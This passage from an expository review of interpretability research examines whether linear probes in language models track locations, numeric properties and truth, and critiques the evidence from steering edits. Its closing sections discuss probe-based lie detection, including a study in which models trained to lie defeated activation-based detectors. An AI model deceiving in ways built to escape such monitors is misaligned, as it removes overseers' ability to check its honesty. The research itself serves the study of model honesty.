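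In the main test, GPT-Neo had to complete a prompt consisting of a city's name and the words "is located in the country of". The researchers edited the activation of the name's last token at layer 12, in 80 steps, and checked whether the most probable next token began the correct country's name.

| Measure | Moved toward the true location | Moved away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.0018 | −0.4959 |
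| Correct country among the five most probable tokens | +0.0035 | −0.6984 |
| Score of the correct country before conversion to a probability | +0.0118 | −9.25 |

An improvement of 0.0018 is fewer than two additional correct answers per thousand cities. The gain isn't a fluke, since it averaged 0.0019 over 100 repetitions with different random seeds. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-Neo was already performing close to its best, so better locations could improve it only slightly, while removing the locations made it much worse.

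Their own results are evidence against this explanation. Moving the encoded location away from the true one lowered accuracy by about 0.50, to nearly zero, so accuracy must have started at only about 0.50. About half of the answers were wrong, and correcting the encoded location fixed almost none of them. This is in effect Harding's test for misrepresentation, with a nearly negative result. If wrong locations had caused many of the errors, the edit should have fixed more of them. Some of the errors may have had nothing to do with location, for example if GPT-Neo put "the" before a country's name.

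The large drop is also weak evidence, because the two edits can differ greatly in size. Suppose the procedure minimizes squared error, one of the two measures that Chen and colleagues used, and each step changes the probe's error by a tenth. After 80 steps, an error of 5 degrees shrinks to about 0.001 degrees if the steps move toward the target, and grows to about 10,000 degrees if they move away. An error that large is far outside the range of real latitudes, and the activation is then unlike any that the later layers normally receive. The other measure, distance on the globe, has a maximum, but it doesn't keep the activation within its normal range either.

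The asymmetry therefore shows that the activation at a city's name matters when the model names the country, which nobody doubted, but not that the location encoded in that activation matters. Random edits as large as those in the 80 steps would help to determine whether the location matters, but Chen and colleagues report a random control only for another test.

In that test, the researchers trained a separate classifier to predict a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Edits toward the true location made the classifier more accurate, edits away from it made it less accurate, and random noise made no difference. When they edited Tokyo's representation toward Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change its answer.

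The Tokyo edit is more informative than the drop in accuracy, because the target determines in advance which countries should gain. But the classifier isn't part of GPT-Neo, so the result shows that a change in the middle of the model is still detectable at the end without showing that GPT-Neo uses it to choose the next word.

Even if GPT-Neo itself had switched from Japan to Argentina, it might not represent coordinates. The earlier example with markers for France, Kenya and Australia shows why.

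The most efficient way to change the probe's estimate is to move the activation along the probe's weights for the three markers, (47, 0, −25). The table shows the result for a French town, assuming the model names the country with the strongest marker.

| Target latitude | Edited activation | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 47 (no edit) | (1, 0, 0) | France |
| 0 | (0.22, 0, 0.41) | Australia |
| −25 | (−0.19, 0, 0.64) | Australia |

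Moving the town to Australia's latitude makes the model answer "Australia", although its activations contain no latitudes. Moving the town to an intermediate target, 0 degrees, shows that the model relies on markers instead. A model that used latitude would answer "Kenya" there, but the Kenyan marker has a weight of zero, so the edit doesn't change it. An experiment on a real model would have to move a city halfway to its target and check whether the model places it in the country that lies there.

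### Shifting birth years and longitudes

Intermediate values are easier to test for numeric properties, because a model can output any year or elevation. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, studied Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B. They prompted the models for people's birth and death years and for the latitude, longitude, population and elevation of places, using 1,000 well-known people or places for each property.

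Heinzerling and Inui looked for directions with partial least squares, which, unlike principal component analysis, finds directions that vary together with a chosen quantity. They used the model's own answer, right or wrong, as that quantity because they wanted to know what determines the output. In Llama-2-13B, seven directions were enough to predict the stated birth year with an R² of 0.91, and ten predicted the stated latitude with an R² of 0.82. Predicting longitude with an R² of 0.79 took 17 directions, and the R² for elevation never exceeded 0.43.

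They then added multiples of a single direction to the activations at a name and up to three tokens around it, in five neighboring layers about 30 percent of the way through the model. They tried 80 strengths on each of 100 people or places they had not used for fitting. They took the range of strengths from the training examples, which should keep the edits from becoming as large as Chen and colleagues' edits could. The table shows Llama-2-13B's outputs when they prompted it for the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902.

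| Strength of the edit | First direction | Fifth direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1929 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |

The answers move the right way, through plausible intermediate years, but in jumps. Heinzerling and Inui measured how consistently the answers move using the rank correlation between the strength of the edit and the answer. The correlation is 0.91 for the first direction, despite the detour to 1619, and 0.98 for the fifth.

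Across the 100 test cases, the average correlation for Llama-2-13B was 0.90 for the year a person's career began, 0.88 for elevation, 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Properties that were easier to decode, as measured by R², were not always easier to shift. Elevation was the hardest to decode but had the second-highest correlation, while longitude was much easier to decode and had the lowest.

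Rank correlation ignores the size of each change. When Heinzerling and Inui shifted the model's representation of Zittau, a German town, along the "population" direction, the model's answer for the town's population went from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then to 7.5 billion. The last two are roughly the populations of China and the Earth. The rank correlation for this sequence was 0.98.

The bigger problem is side effects. Heinzerling and Inui also applied each direction while asking about a different property. For example, they added the birth-year direction while asking for a person's year of death.

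| Model | Average correlation, property they meant to change | Average correlation, other properties |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.85 | 0.58 |

(The average of 0.85 has a spread of only 0.07, which doesn't fit the 0.55 for longitude, so the two sets of figures probably come from different calculations.) Some side effects are reasonable. The birth-year direction changed the stated year of death with a correlation of 0.68, and people born later usually die later. But in the smaller model, a direction affects other properties almost as consistently as its own. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the properties may share a general scale from small to large, which the model converts into years, meters or degrees depending on the question.

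If so, an edit that raises a city's stated latitude may only make the model state a larger number, without changing where it places the city. By Harding's standard, the edit changes too many other things to show that the model uses latitude in particular. Heinzerling and Inui report no comparison with edits along random directions, but simply damaging the model's activations would be unlikely to put the answers in the right order so often.

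These directions may also differ from the ones found in 2023, because the prompts were different. Gurnee and Tegmark usually gave Llama-2 only a name, while Heinzerling and Inui gave it questions such as "What is the longitude of Pine Bluff?". By the time the model reaches the name in such a question, it has already processed the request for a longitude, so the direction may encode the number it is about to output rather than a position it associates with Pine Bluff. One test would be to edit Popper's birth year in the model's activations and then ask whether he was older than Einstein. Heinzerling and Inui leave open whether the order of people along a birth-year direction affects such comparisons.

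### Making the model accept a false statement

The causal evidence is stronger for truth. Marks and Tegmark gave Llama-2 a prompt with two labeled statements about Spanish words, one true and one false, followed by a new statement and the words "This statement is:". To try to make the model judge false statements true and true ones false, they added a truth direction to the activations around the new statement's final period if it was false, and subtracted the direction if it was true.

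They measured the model's judgment by

PD = P(TRUE) − P(FALSE)

where P is the probability of each word as the next token. The normalized indirect effect is the share of the normal difference between false and true statements that the edit covers:

effect = (PD of edited false statements − PD of false statements) / (PD of true statements − PD of false statements)

Suppose PD averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.7 for true ones, and the edit raises the average for false statements to 0.5. The effect is (0.5 + 0.6) / (0.7 + 0.6), or about 0.85. An edit that does nothing scores 0. A score of 1 means that the edit raises the average PD for false statements to the normal average for true ones, and scores can exceed 1. For the opposite edit, true and false statements switch places in the formula.

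The next table gives the effects for directions from three fitting methods: logistic regression (LR), the mass-mean probe (MM) and contrast-consistent search (CCS).

| Fitted on | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | LR | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | MM | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | LR | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
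| Cities and negated cities | MM | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negated cities | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | LR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | MM | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | LR | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | MM | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Larger and smaller than | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
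| Likely and unlikely text | LR | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | MM | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Many of these directions almost completely change the model's judgment of statements about Spanish words, though none were computed from such statements. A direction computed from sentences about cities moves Llama-2-13B's judgment of wrong translations 85 percent of the way to its judgment of correct ones. Marks and Tegmark computed the directions from statements without asking the model to judge them, so the directions can't simply be a learned preference for the word TRUE or FALSE in the prompt.

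The number comparisons are another case in which a probe's accuracy does not match its direction's effect on the model. Probes fitted on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together transferred very well to the Spanish translations, but in the 13B model their directions had some of the weakest effects in the table. Adding the "smaller than" statements improved the mass-mean probe's accuracy on Spanish translations but reduced its direction's effect on false ones from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark had expected both accuracy and effect to improve, and they call the result surprising.

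### Why mass-mean directions work better

On the datasets of true and false statements, the mass-mean direction has a larger effect than the directions from the other methods in 14 of 16 comparisons. The difference is often large in the 13B model. On cities and negated cities, for example, the effect is 0.85 for the mass-mean direction and 0.33 for logistic regression. The probes classify Spanish translations about equally well, so accuracy can't explain the difference in effect.

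Marks and Tegmark attribute the difference to logistic regression tilting its direction to avoid interference from other features. Part of the advantage may also come from how they set the size of the edits. They scaled each direction so that adding it moves its own probe's output from the value for the average false statement to the value for the average true one.

In the earlier two-number example, truth lay along (1, 0), and the mass-mean edit is the difference between the averages, (2, 0). Logistic regression found the direction (1.1, −1), which this rule scales to about (1.09, −1.00). After this second edit, the logistic regression probe scores the average false statement as true, but the edit has moved the statement only 55 percent of the distance along the truth direction and has also shifted the other feature.

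The edit for logistic regression is also shorter, with a length of about 1.5 instead of 2. The further apart the two directions point, the shorter the edit becomes. Some of the weak effects could therefore come from shorter edits rather than from a wrong direction. A comparison at equal lengths would settle this, but Marks and Tegmark don't report one.

### The direction from likely text

The direction that separates likely from unlikely text should serve as a control, because it isn't derived from true and false statements. But its mass-mean version scores 0.70 in the 13B model and 0.68 in the 70B model when used to make the model treat false statements as true. Marks and Tegmark describe it as a surprisingly good baseline that is still weaker than the truth directions, but in the 70B model only one truth direction, the mass-mean direction from cities and negated cities, does better on false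 statements.

They suggest that the test statements may be responsible, since correct Spanish translations are also more probable text than incorrect ones. An edit that makes a wrong translation look more plausible could therefore make the model call it true. But they list the effect as an open question, because probes fitted on likely text are generally poor at classifying true and false statements.

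The likely-text direction is much weaker in the opposite edit, which tries to make the model reject true statements (0.27 in the 70B model, against 0.89 to 1.03 for the truth directions). So the truth directions contain something that the likely-text direction lacks, at least for this edit. Negated translations would better test whether plausibility explains the likely-text direction's effect, because there the more plausible statement tends to be the false one. If the direction still made the model accept false statements, plausibility would be a poor explanation.

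Marks and Tegmark measured the effects only on ordinary Spanish translations, and they do not report a comparison with random directions of the same length. Under Harding's framework, they would also need to check that the edits don't affect unrelated properties of the statement. Even so, the edits change the answer both from true to false and from false to true, by amounts close to the natural difference between true and false statements. No experiment on places or dates has produced a comparable result.

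### From the input to the output

Editing one direction and observing the answer does not reveal the steps in between. A fuller account would explain how the model computes a quantity, where it uses the result, and which mistakes it will make. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, by then at the AI company Anthropic, and his colleagues gave such an account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width.

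To decide when to break a line, the model has to keep track of how many characters it has written on the current one. If a line holds 50 characters and already has 44, a nine-letter word has to go on the next line. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the count along a curve in its activations rather than a straight line. Many features each respond to a certain range of counts, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to certain locations. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens, then twist this curve so that the model can estimate how much room is left. The model combines that estimate with the length of the next word so that a linear boundary separates the cases that need a line break from those that don't.

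They confirmed the steps with interventions. They also found character sequences that disrupt the counting, which they compare to visual illusions.

A comparable account of Llama-2's map would explain how the layers compute a town's location from its name and how that location reaches the token where the model answers a question about distance or direction. It should also predict which towns the model will get wrong, and by how much.

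## Whether the truth direction tracks truth

Adding a truth direction to Llama-2's activations makes the model label wrong translations as true, so the model uses that direction when it classifies statements. But the direction may represent what most people believe rather than what is true. The edit would have the same effect in either case, because people who know Spanish are rarely wrong about what "carne" means.

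The direction might track common belief instead of truth, or how strongly the words in a statement are associated. Or there might be no general truth direction, only separate but partly overlapping features for the truth of statements about cities, numbers or translations. A few examples show where truth, common belief and word association differ.

| Statement | True? | Commonly believed? | Closely associated words? |
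|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | yes | no |
| Bats are blind | no | yes | yes |
| Bats are not blind | yes | no | yes |

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their datasets contain only statements like the first four and so can't separate truth from common belief.

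Misconceptions about bats would help distinguish common belief from the model's own beliefs only if the model doesn't repeat them. If Llama-2 answers that bats can see, but its activation for "Bats are blind" falls on the true side, the direction probably tracks common belief. If Llama-2 answers that bats are blind, the same activation fits either explanation.

### Probes that fail on "not"

Doubts about truth probes began with tests on negated statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which are small neural networks, on a first-generation LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers. They trained each probe on statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested it on a topic they had left out. They also tested it on the same statements with "not" added.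 The table gives the accuracies.

| Tested on | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Negated facts | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Negated facts, after extra training | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Companies | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Negated companies | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Negated companies, after extra training | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Most of the probes did worse than chance on negated statements, as one would expect if they had learned something like association. The probes still did little better than guessing after extra training on the affirmative version of every test statement and on negated statements from the other topic. For the test on negated facts, the extra training included 550 negated statements about companies.

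Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably not found a representation of truth. That is fair, but the model could still have had one. They tested only three layers near the top, and a flexible probe can easily learn features that don't transfer. Simpler probes on lower layers of Llama-2, trained on statements about cities and their negations, later classified nearly all negated statements about translations correctly.

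### Properties that coincide with truth

The conceptual half of Levinstein and Herrmann's argument is harder to answer with better probes. A probe learns to predict labels that a person must be able to assign with confidence, which excludes claims such as "France is hexagonal" and "a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment." Among the settled claims that remain, many other properties coincide with truth. Nearly all the true ones also appear in textbooks, are easy to verify online and are accepted by scientists.

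A probe trained to detect truth may instead learn something that only correlates with truth in its training data. Similarly, an image classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand may learn to recognize grass and sand, and then call a cow on a beach a camel. Wrong labels make this problem worse. One dataset labels as true the claim that humans have five senses, which is commonly believed but not clearly correct, so a probe that tracks common belief scores higher on it than one that tracks truth.

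A probe that needs no labels might seem to avoid the problem. Contrast-consistent search, the method that Collin Burns and colleagues introduced, fits a probe on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. In Levinstein and Herrmann's notation, simplified, it minimizes the average of

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ is the probe's output for the statement and p⁻ its output for the negation. The left-hand term is small when the two outputs add up to 1, and the right-hand term is small when one of them is close to 0. Nothing in the formula refers to truth.

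A probe that outputs 0.99 for every sentence without "not" and 0.01 for every sentence with it has a nearly perfect loss of 0.0001, but it is right only half the time. Levinstein and Herrmann got almost exactly this result. In the top layer of their LLaMA model, the probe's average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 55 percent. They had normalized the activations to hide which sentences contained "not", but the probe still separated them.

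The method sometimes works. On Llama-2, the contrast-consistent probes that Marks and Tegmark fitted on number comparisons transferred very well to Spanish translations. But a low loss can't show whether a probe tracks truth or something else, such as common belief. A probe for common belief would output 1 for "Bats are blind" and 0 for "Bats are not blind", so it would have the lowest possible loss on this pair and be wrong about both statements. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues similarly argued in 2023 that unsupervised probes find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, which need not represent the model's knowledge.

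### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for calling a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. They argue that no single standard is enough. Azaria and Mitchell had relied on accuracy alone, and Burns and colleagues mainly on coherence.

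Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should have learned, though not about everything. Similarly, a visitor trying to understand a foreign language would assume that its speakers know whether it is raining, but not that they understand monetary policy. Llama-2 does well on this criterion, with probe accuracies above 95 percent on several sets of simple statements.

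A probe's accuracy alone can mislead, as Levinstein and Herrmann had shown with an analogy. If an uncle is always wrong about the stock market, someone can make excellent forecasts by reversing his advice, but those forecasts are not what the uncle believes. A probe can similarly turn whatever is in a model's activations into correct answers, even if the model does not represent those answers as true.

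Coherence means that the represented beliefs fit together. If the model represents "Paris is in France" as true, it should represent the negation as false and any paraphrase as true. The representation should also cover sentences joined by "and" or "or".

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a probe will label a statement and its negation consistently, with one true and the other false. Suppose a probe classifies 90 percent of statements and 90 percent of their negations correctly, and its errors are independent. Its labels are consistent when it is right about both or wrong about both, which happens in 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent, of pairs. In the other 18 percent, it labels both true or both false. Marks and Tegmark report accuracy for each dataset rather than consistency within pairs, so their results test consistency only indirectly.

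Uniformity means that one method of reading the representation works for every subject. A direction that is right about cities but has to be reversed for numbers would not be uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein saw weak evidence against uniformity in Llama-2, because true and false statements separate along different axes for statements about cities and for their negations.

The transfer from number comparisons to Spanish suggests that the direction does track truth. But Marks and Tegmark report that in the 70B model, mass-mean probes fitted on cities and negated cities generalized poorly, while those fitted on number comparisons did well. They couldn't explain the difference. If the model had one dominant truth direction, fitting probes on either pair of datasets should have recovered it.

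Use means that the model relies on the representation as one relies on a belief. The edits to Llama-2's activations are good evidence of this, but only for prompts that ask the model to label a statement TRUE or FALSE. Herrmann and Levinstein's idea of use is broader. Suppose a prompt asks what to take on a rainy walk, and a researcher edits the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it had been using the belief to give advice. Nobody has reported such a test on Llama-2's truth direction.

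Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four standards. Large models did well on accuracy, and edits along the probe directions reliably changed their behavior. Truth directions were consistent across subjects when the training data was diverse, but coherence was only moderate. The results were more encouraging for individual attention heads than for the whole residual stream. Mendozza and Søgaard take the results as support for the view that language models can have beliefs, at least on philosophical theories that define a belief by the role it plays.

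### A second direction

Lennart Bürger and colleagues argued in 2024 that probes fail on negated statements because truth involves two directions. Their account amounts to

activation = average + t × G + t × a × P

where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and a is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. G is a general truth direction, and P is a direction whose relation to truth reverses when the sentence contains "not".

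The product t × a is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both statements about Japan. It depends only on whether the city is in the country, so this account closely matches the earlier example in which truth and association are added together. As in that example, a probe fitted only on affirmative statements classifies negated ones correctly if G is longer than P, and incorrectly if P is longer.

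Angelos Poulis and colleagues, in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, followed both directions through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one gets 0.

Probes fitted on ordinary statements about cities separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, the same probes scored close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, then recovered in the middle layers. The changes in the two directions were consistent with the formula. At layer 7, P explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variance and G about 10 percent. At layer 12 each explained about 33 percent, and by layer 16 G explained more than P.

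Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues regard the two-dimensional structure as a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. The formula still describes all the stages if the lengths of G and P change from layer to layer. The axes in Llama-2-13B go through the same sequence, from opposite to perpendicular to aligned.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Yuntai Bao and colleagues suggest that failures to generalize to negated statements may come from the model rather than the probe. They fitted four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in each of Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. In the stronger models, the kind of probe made little difference.

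Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe could pass while doing barely better than chance. They also tested only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. A probe from a few layers higher might have passed on more topics. Capability may well matter, but these results don't separate its effect from that of the choice of layer.

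In a control experiment, they replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. Probes for statements about animals then scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. The separation between true and false statements therefore comes from training, and a probe can't construct it from just any activations.

### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

Poulis and colleagues found that even a direction that recovers on negated statements stops working when a statement takes more steps to check. One of their harder tasks uses statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". Checking this statement requires the same kind of fact as before, but also counting.

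Probes fitted on lists of two cities were almost perfect on other two-city lists, which a model can evaluate by checking both cities, without counting. Their scores dropped as soon as a list had three cities, and were only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe fitted directly on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations contained some information about which counts were right, but mostly not along the direction found with shorter lists.

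Probes fitted on arithmetic gave mixed results. Those fitted on single operations, such as "37 + 15 = 52", averaged 0.96 at layer 25 on simple statements about cities, including negated and joined ones. Like the transfer from number comparisons to Spanish in Llama-2, this is strong evidence against entirely separate truth features for each subject. But probes fitted on statements with two operations scored below 0.65 on statements with three.

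These failures may occur because the model represents correctness differently for different tasks, or because it hasn't computed the answer by the end of the sentence. In the second case, there is no representation of correctness for a probe to detect. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's own answers, so their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. They also tested no model with more than about 9 billion parameters.

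Other studies suggest that how well a truth direction generalizes depends on subject matter as well as difficulty. Junteng Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that probes fitted on one task transferred poorly to others, but training on more than 40 datasets helped. In 2026, Zhuofan Josh Ying and colleagues proposed that truth directions range from general to specific, with boundaries between empirical, logical and fictional truth.

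The truth direction also depends on the prompt. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple statements about cities, the truth direction at the end of this prompt was nearly perpendicular to the one without instructions. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions.

Removing "Answer:" but keeping the question eliminated most of the change. The model is about to answer at that word, so the direction there may partly encode the coming answer. Instructions also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts in the Llama models, with probes fitted on two operations reaching 0.96. The model may therefore convert different kinds of correctness into a common format mainly when it has to answer.

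### True, false and neither

A single truth direction also implies that falsehood is the exact opposite of truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) argues against this that a model has no basis for placing some statements along such a direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about city locations, medical uses of drugs and word definitions. Besides true and false statements, they included ones with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which they labeled "neither".

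They then trained three probes for each model and dataset, each separating one class of statement ("true", "false" or "neither") from the other two. If truth and falsehood were exact opposites, the directions for "true" and "false" would lie on one line, and a measure called effective rank would be 1. Two equally strong perpendicular directions would give 2. The average effective rank was 1.93.

The design of the probes could produce that result even if truth lay on a single line. Suppose that true statements have the activation (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and statements with invented names (0, 1). The horizontal axis is truth, and the vertical axis only marks unfamiliar names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used a support vector machine, a classifier that chooses the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the groups.

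| Probe | Direction | Score, true | Score, false | Score, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True against the rest | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| False against the rest | (−1, −1) | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The two directions are perpendicular because both also point away from unfamiliar names. Subtracting one from the other gives (2, 0), which lies along the single truth axis. The real probes also had to separate the ending of a statement from the words before it, which gives both directions another shared component.

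Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad show that a probe that can answer only "true" or "false" is risky in practice. Such probes often classified statements with invented names with high confidence, even with an added procedure for rejecting uncertain cases. The researchers acknowledge that invented names may not be a good substitute for real gaps in a model's knowledge, since a model can recognize that a name is strange without assessing whether it knows the answer.

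They also moved activations along each direction just before a statement's last words and measured how much more this affected the correct ending than a random ending. The effect was 0.44 for their own "true" direction, 0.41 for one based on Bürger's account, and only 0.16 for the mass-mean direction, which had been the most effective in Llama-2. The experiments aren't directly comparable, because Marks and Tegmark edited activations at the end of a complete statement and asked the model whether it was true.

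### When a conversation reverses the direction

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a problem that tests on isolated statements can't reveal. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and paired each with both answers. They then fitted a probe to the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

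In a warm-up experiment, a user told the model that it was "opposite day" and to give the opposite of every real answer. After a few exchanges, the probe's scores reversed, and it classified wrong answers as factual. The probe may have tracked only which answer the model was supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted new probes on questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that the same direction had to work even when the expected answer changed.

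They measured how these probes did with a margin:

margin = sum over questions of (score of the correct answer − score of the wrong answer)

The margin is positive when the probe favors correct answers and negative when it favors wrong ones. Two existing conversations were replayed to Gemma, one in which a model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it talks about chakras and eventually calls itself a god. For basic science questions, the margin stayed roughly the same throughout. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it became negative.

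The reversal occurred in all the layers where factuality was decodable, starting about a third of the way through the model. It also occurred when Lampinen and colleagues had the conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself. When they replayed an argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the representation shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story that the prompt clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

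Whether a language model is conscious is a poor test of factual accuracy, because philosophers disagree about what would settle the question. The chakra conversation is better evidence because its claims are less ambiguous. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be playing a role set up by the conversation. The direction would then track what is true according to the character, which differs from the truth when the character says something false.

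Falsehoods in the prompt don't always have this effect. Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B five worked examples before a multiple-choice question, and their probes did about as well when three of the examples had wrong answers as when all five were correct. Those wrong answers were to other questions and didn't give the model a character to play.

Herrmann and Levinstein left open how stable a model's beliefs should be within a conversation. Some change is reasonable, because a prompt can contain new information, and people also change their minds. But a role-play about chakras contains no evidence that its claims are true, so a representation that reverses in response to it is less like a belief than one that changes only for a reason.

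### Judging whether a model believes what it says

Detecting when a model lies requires comparing its output with what it represents as true. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that interviews job applicants and then justifies its recommendations. If the model relied on race or gender, a plausible justification would hide this, but a measure of its beliefs might reveal it.

The errors a truth probe makes would depend on what the truth direction represents. If it represents common belief, the probe would flag a model that correctly says bats can see, and miss one that says bats are blind despite representing the correct answer internally. If it represents what is true for the character a model is playing, the probe would miss lies told in character. If it represents truth only for simple facts, the probe would be of little use in checking a job recommendation, which depends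 on many facts at once.

A probe can still be useful when mistakes do little harm. Bao and colleagues sampled answers to trivia questions from Llama-3.1-8B, 55 percent of which were correct, and kept only those that a probe classified as true. The probe rejected 20 percent of the answers, and about four fifths of these were wrong. However, only 64 percent of the answers it kept were correct.

Deliberate lying is harder to detect. *Did you lie* trained 13 reasoning models to lie and looked in their written reasoning for evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. Lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse when the model had been trained to lie.
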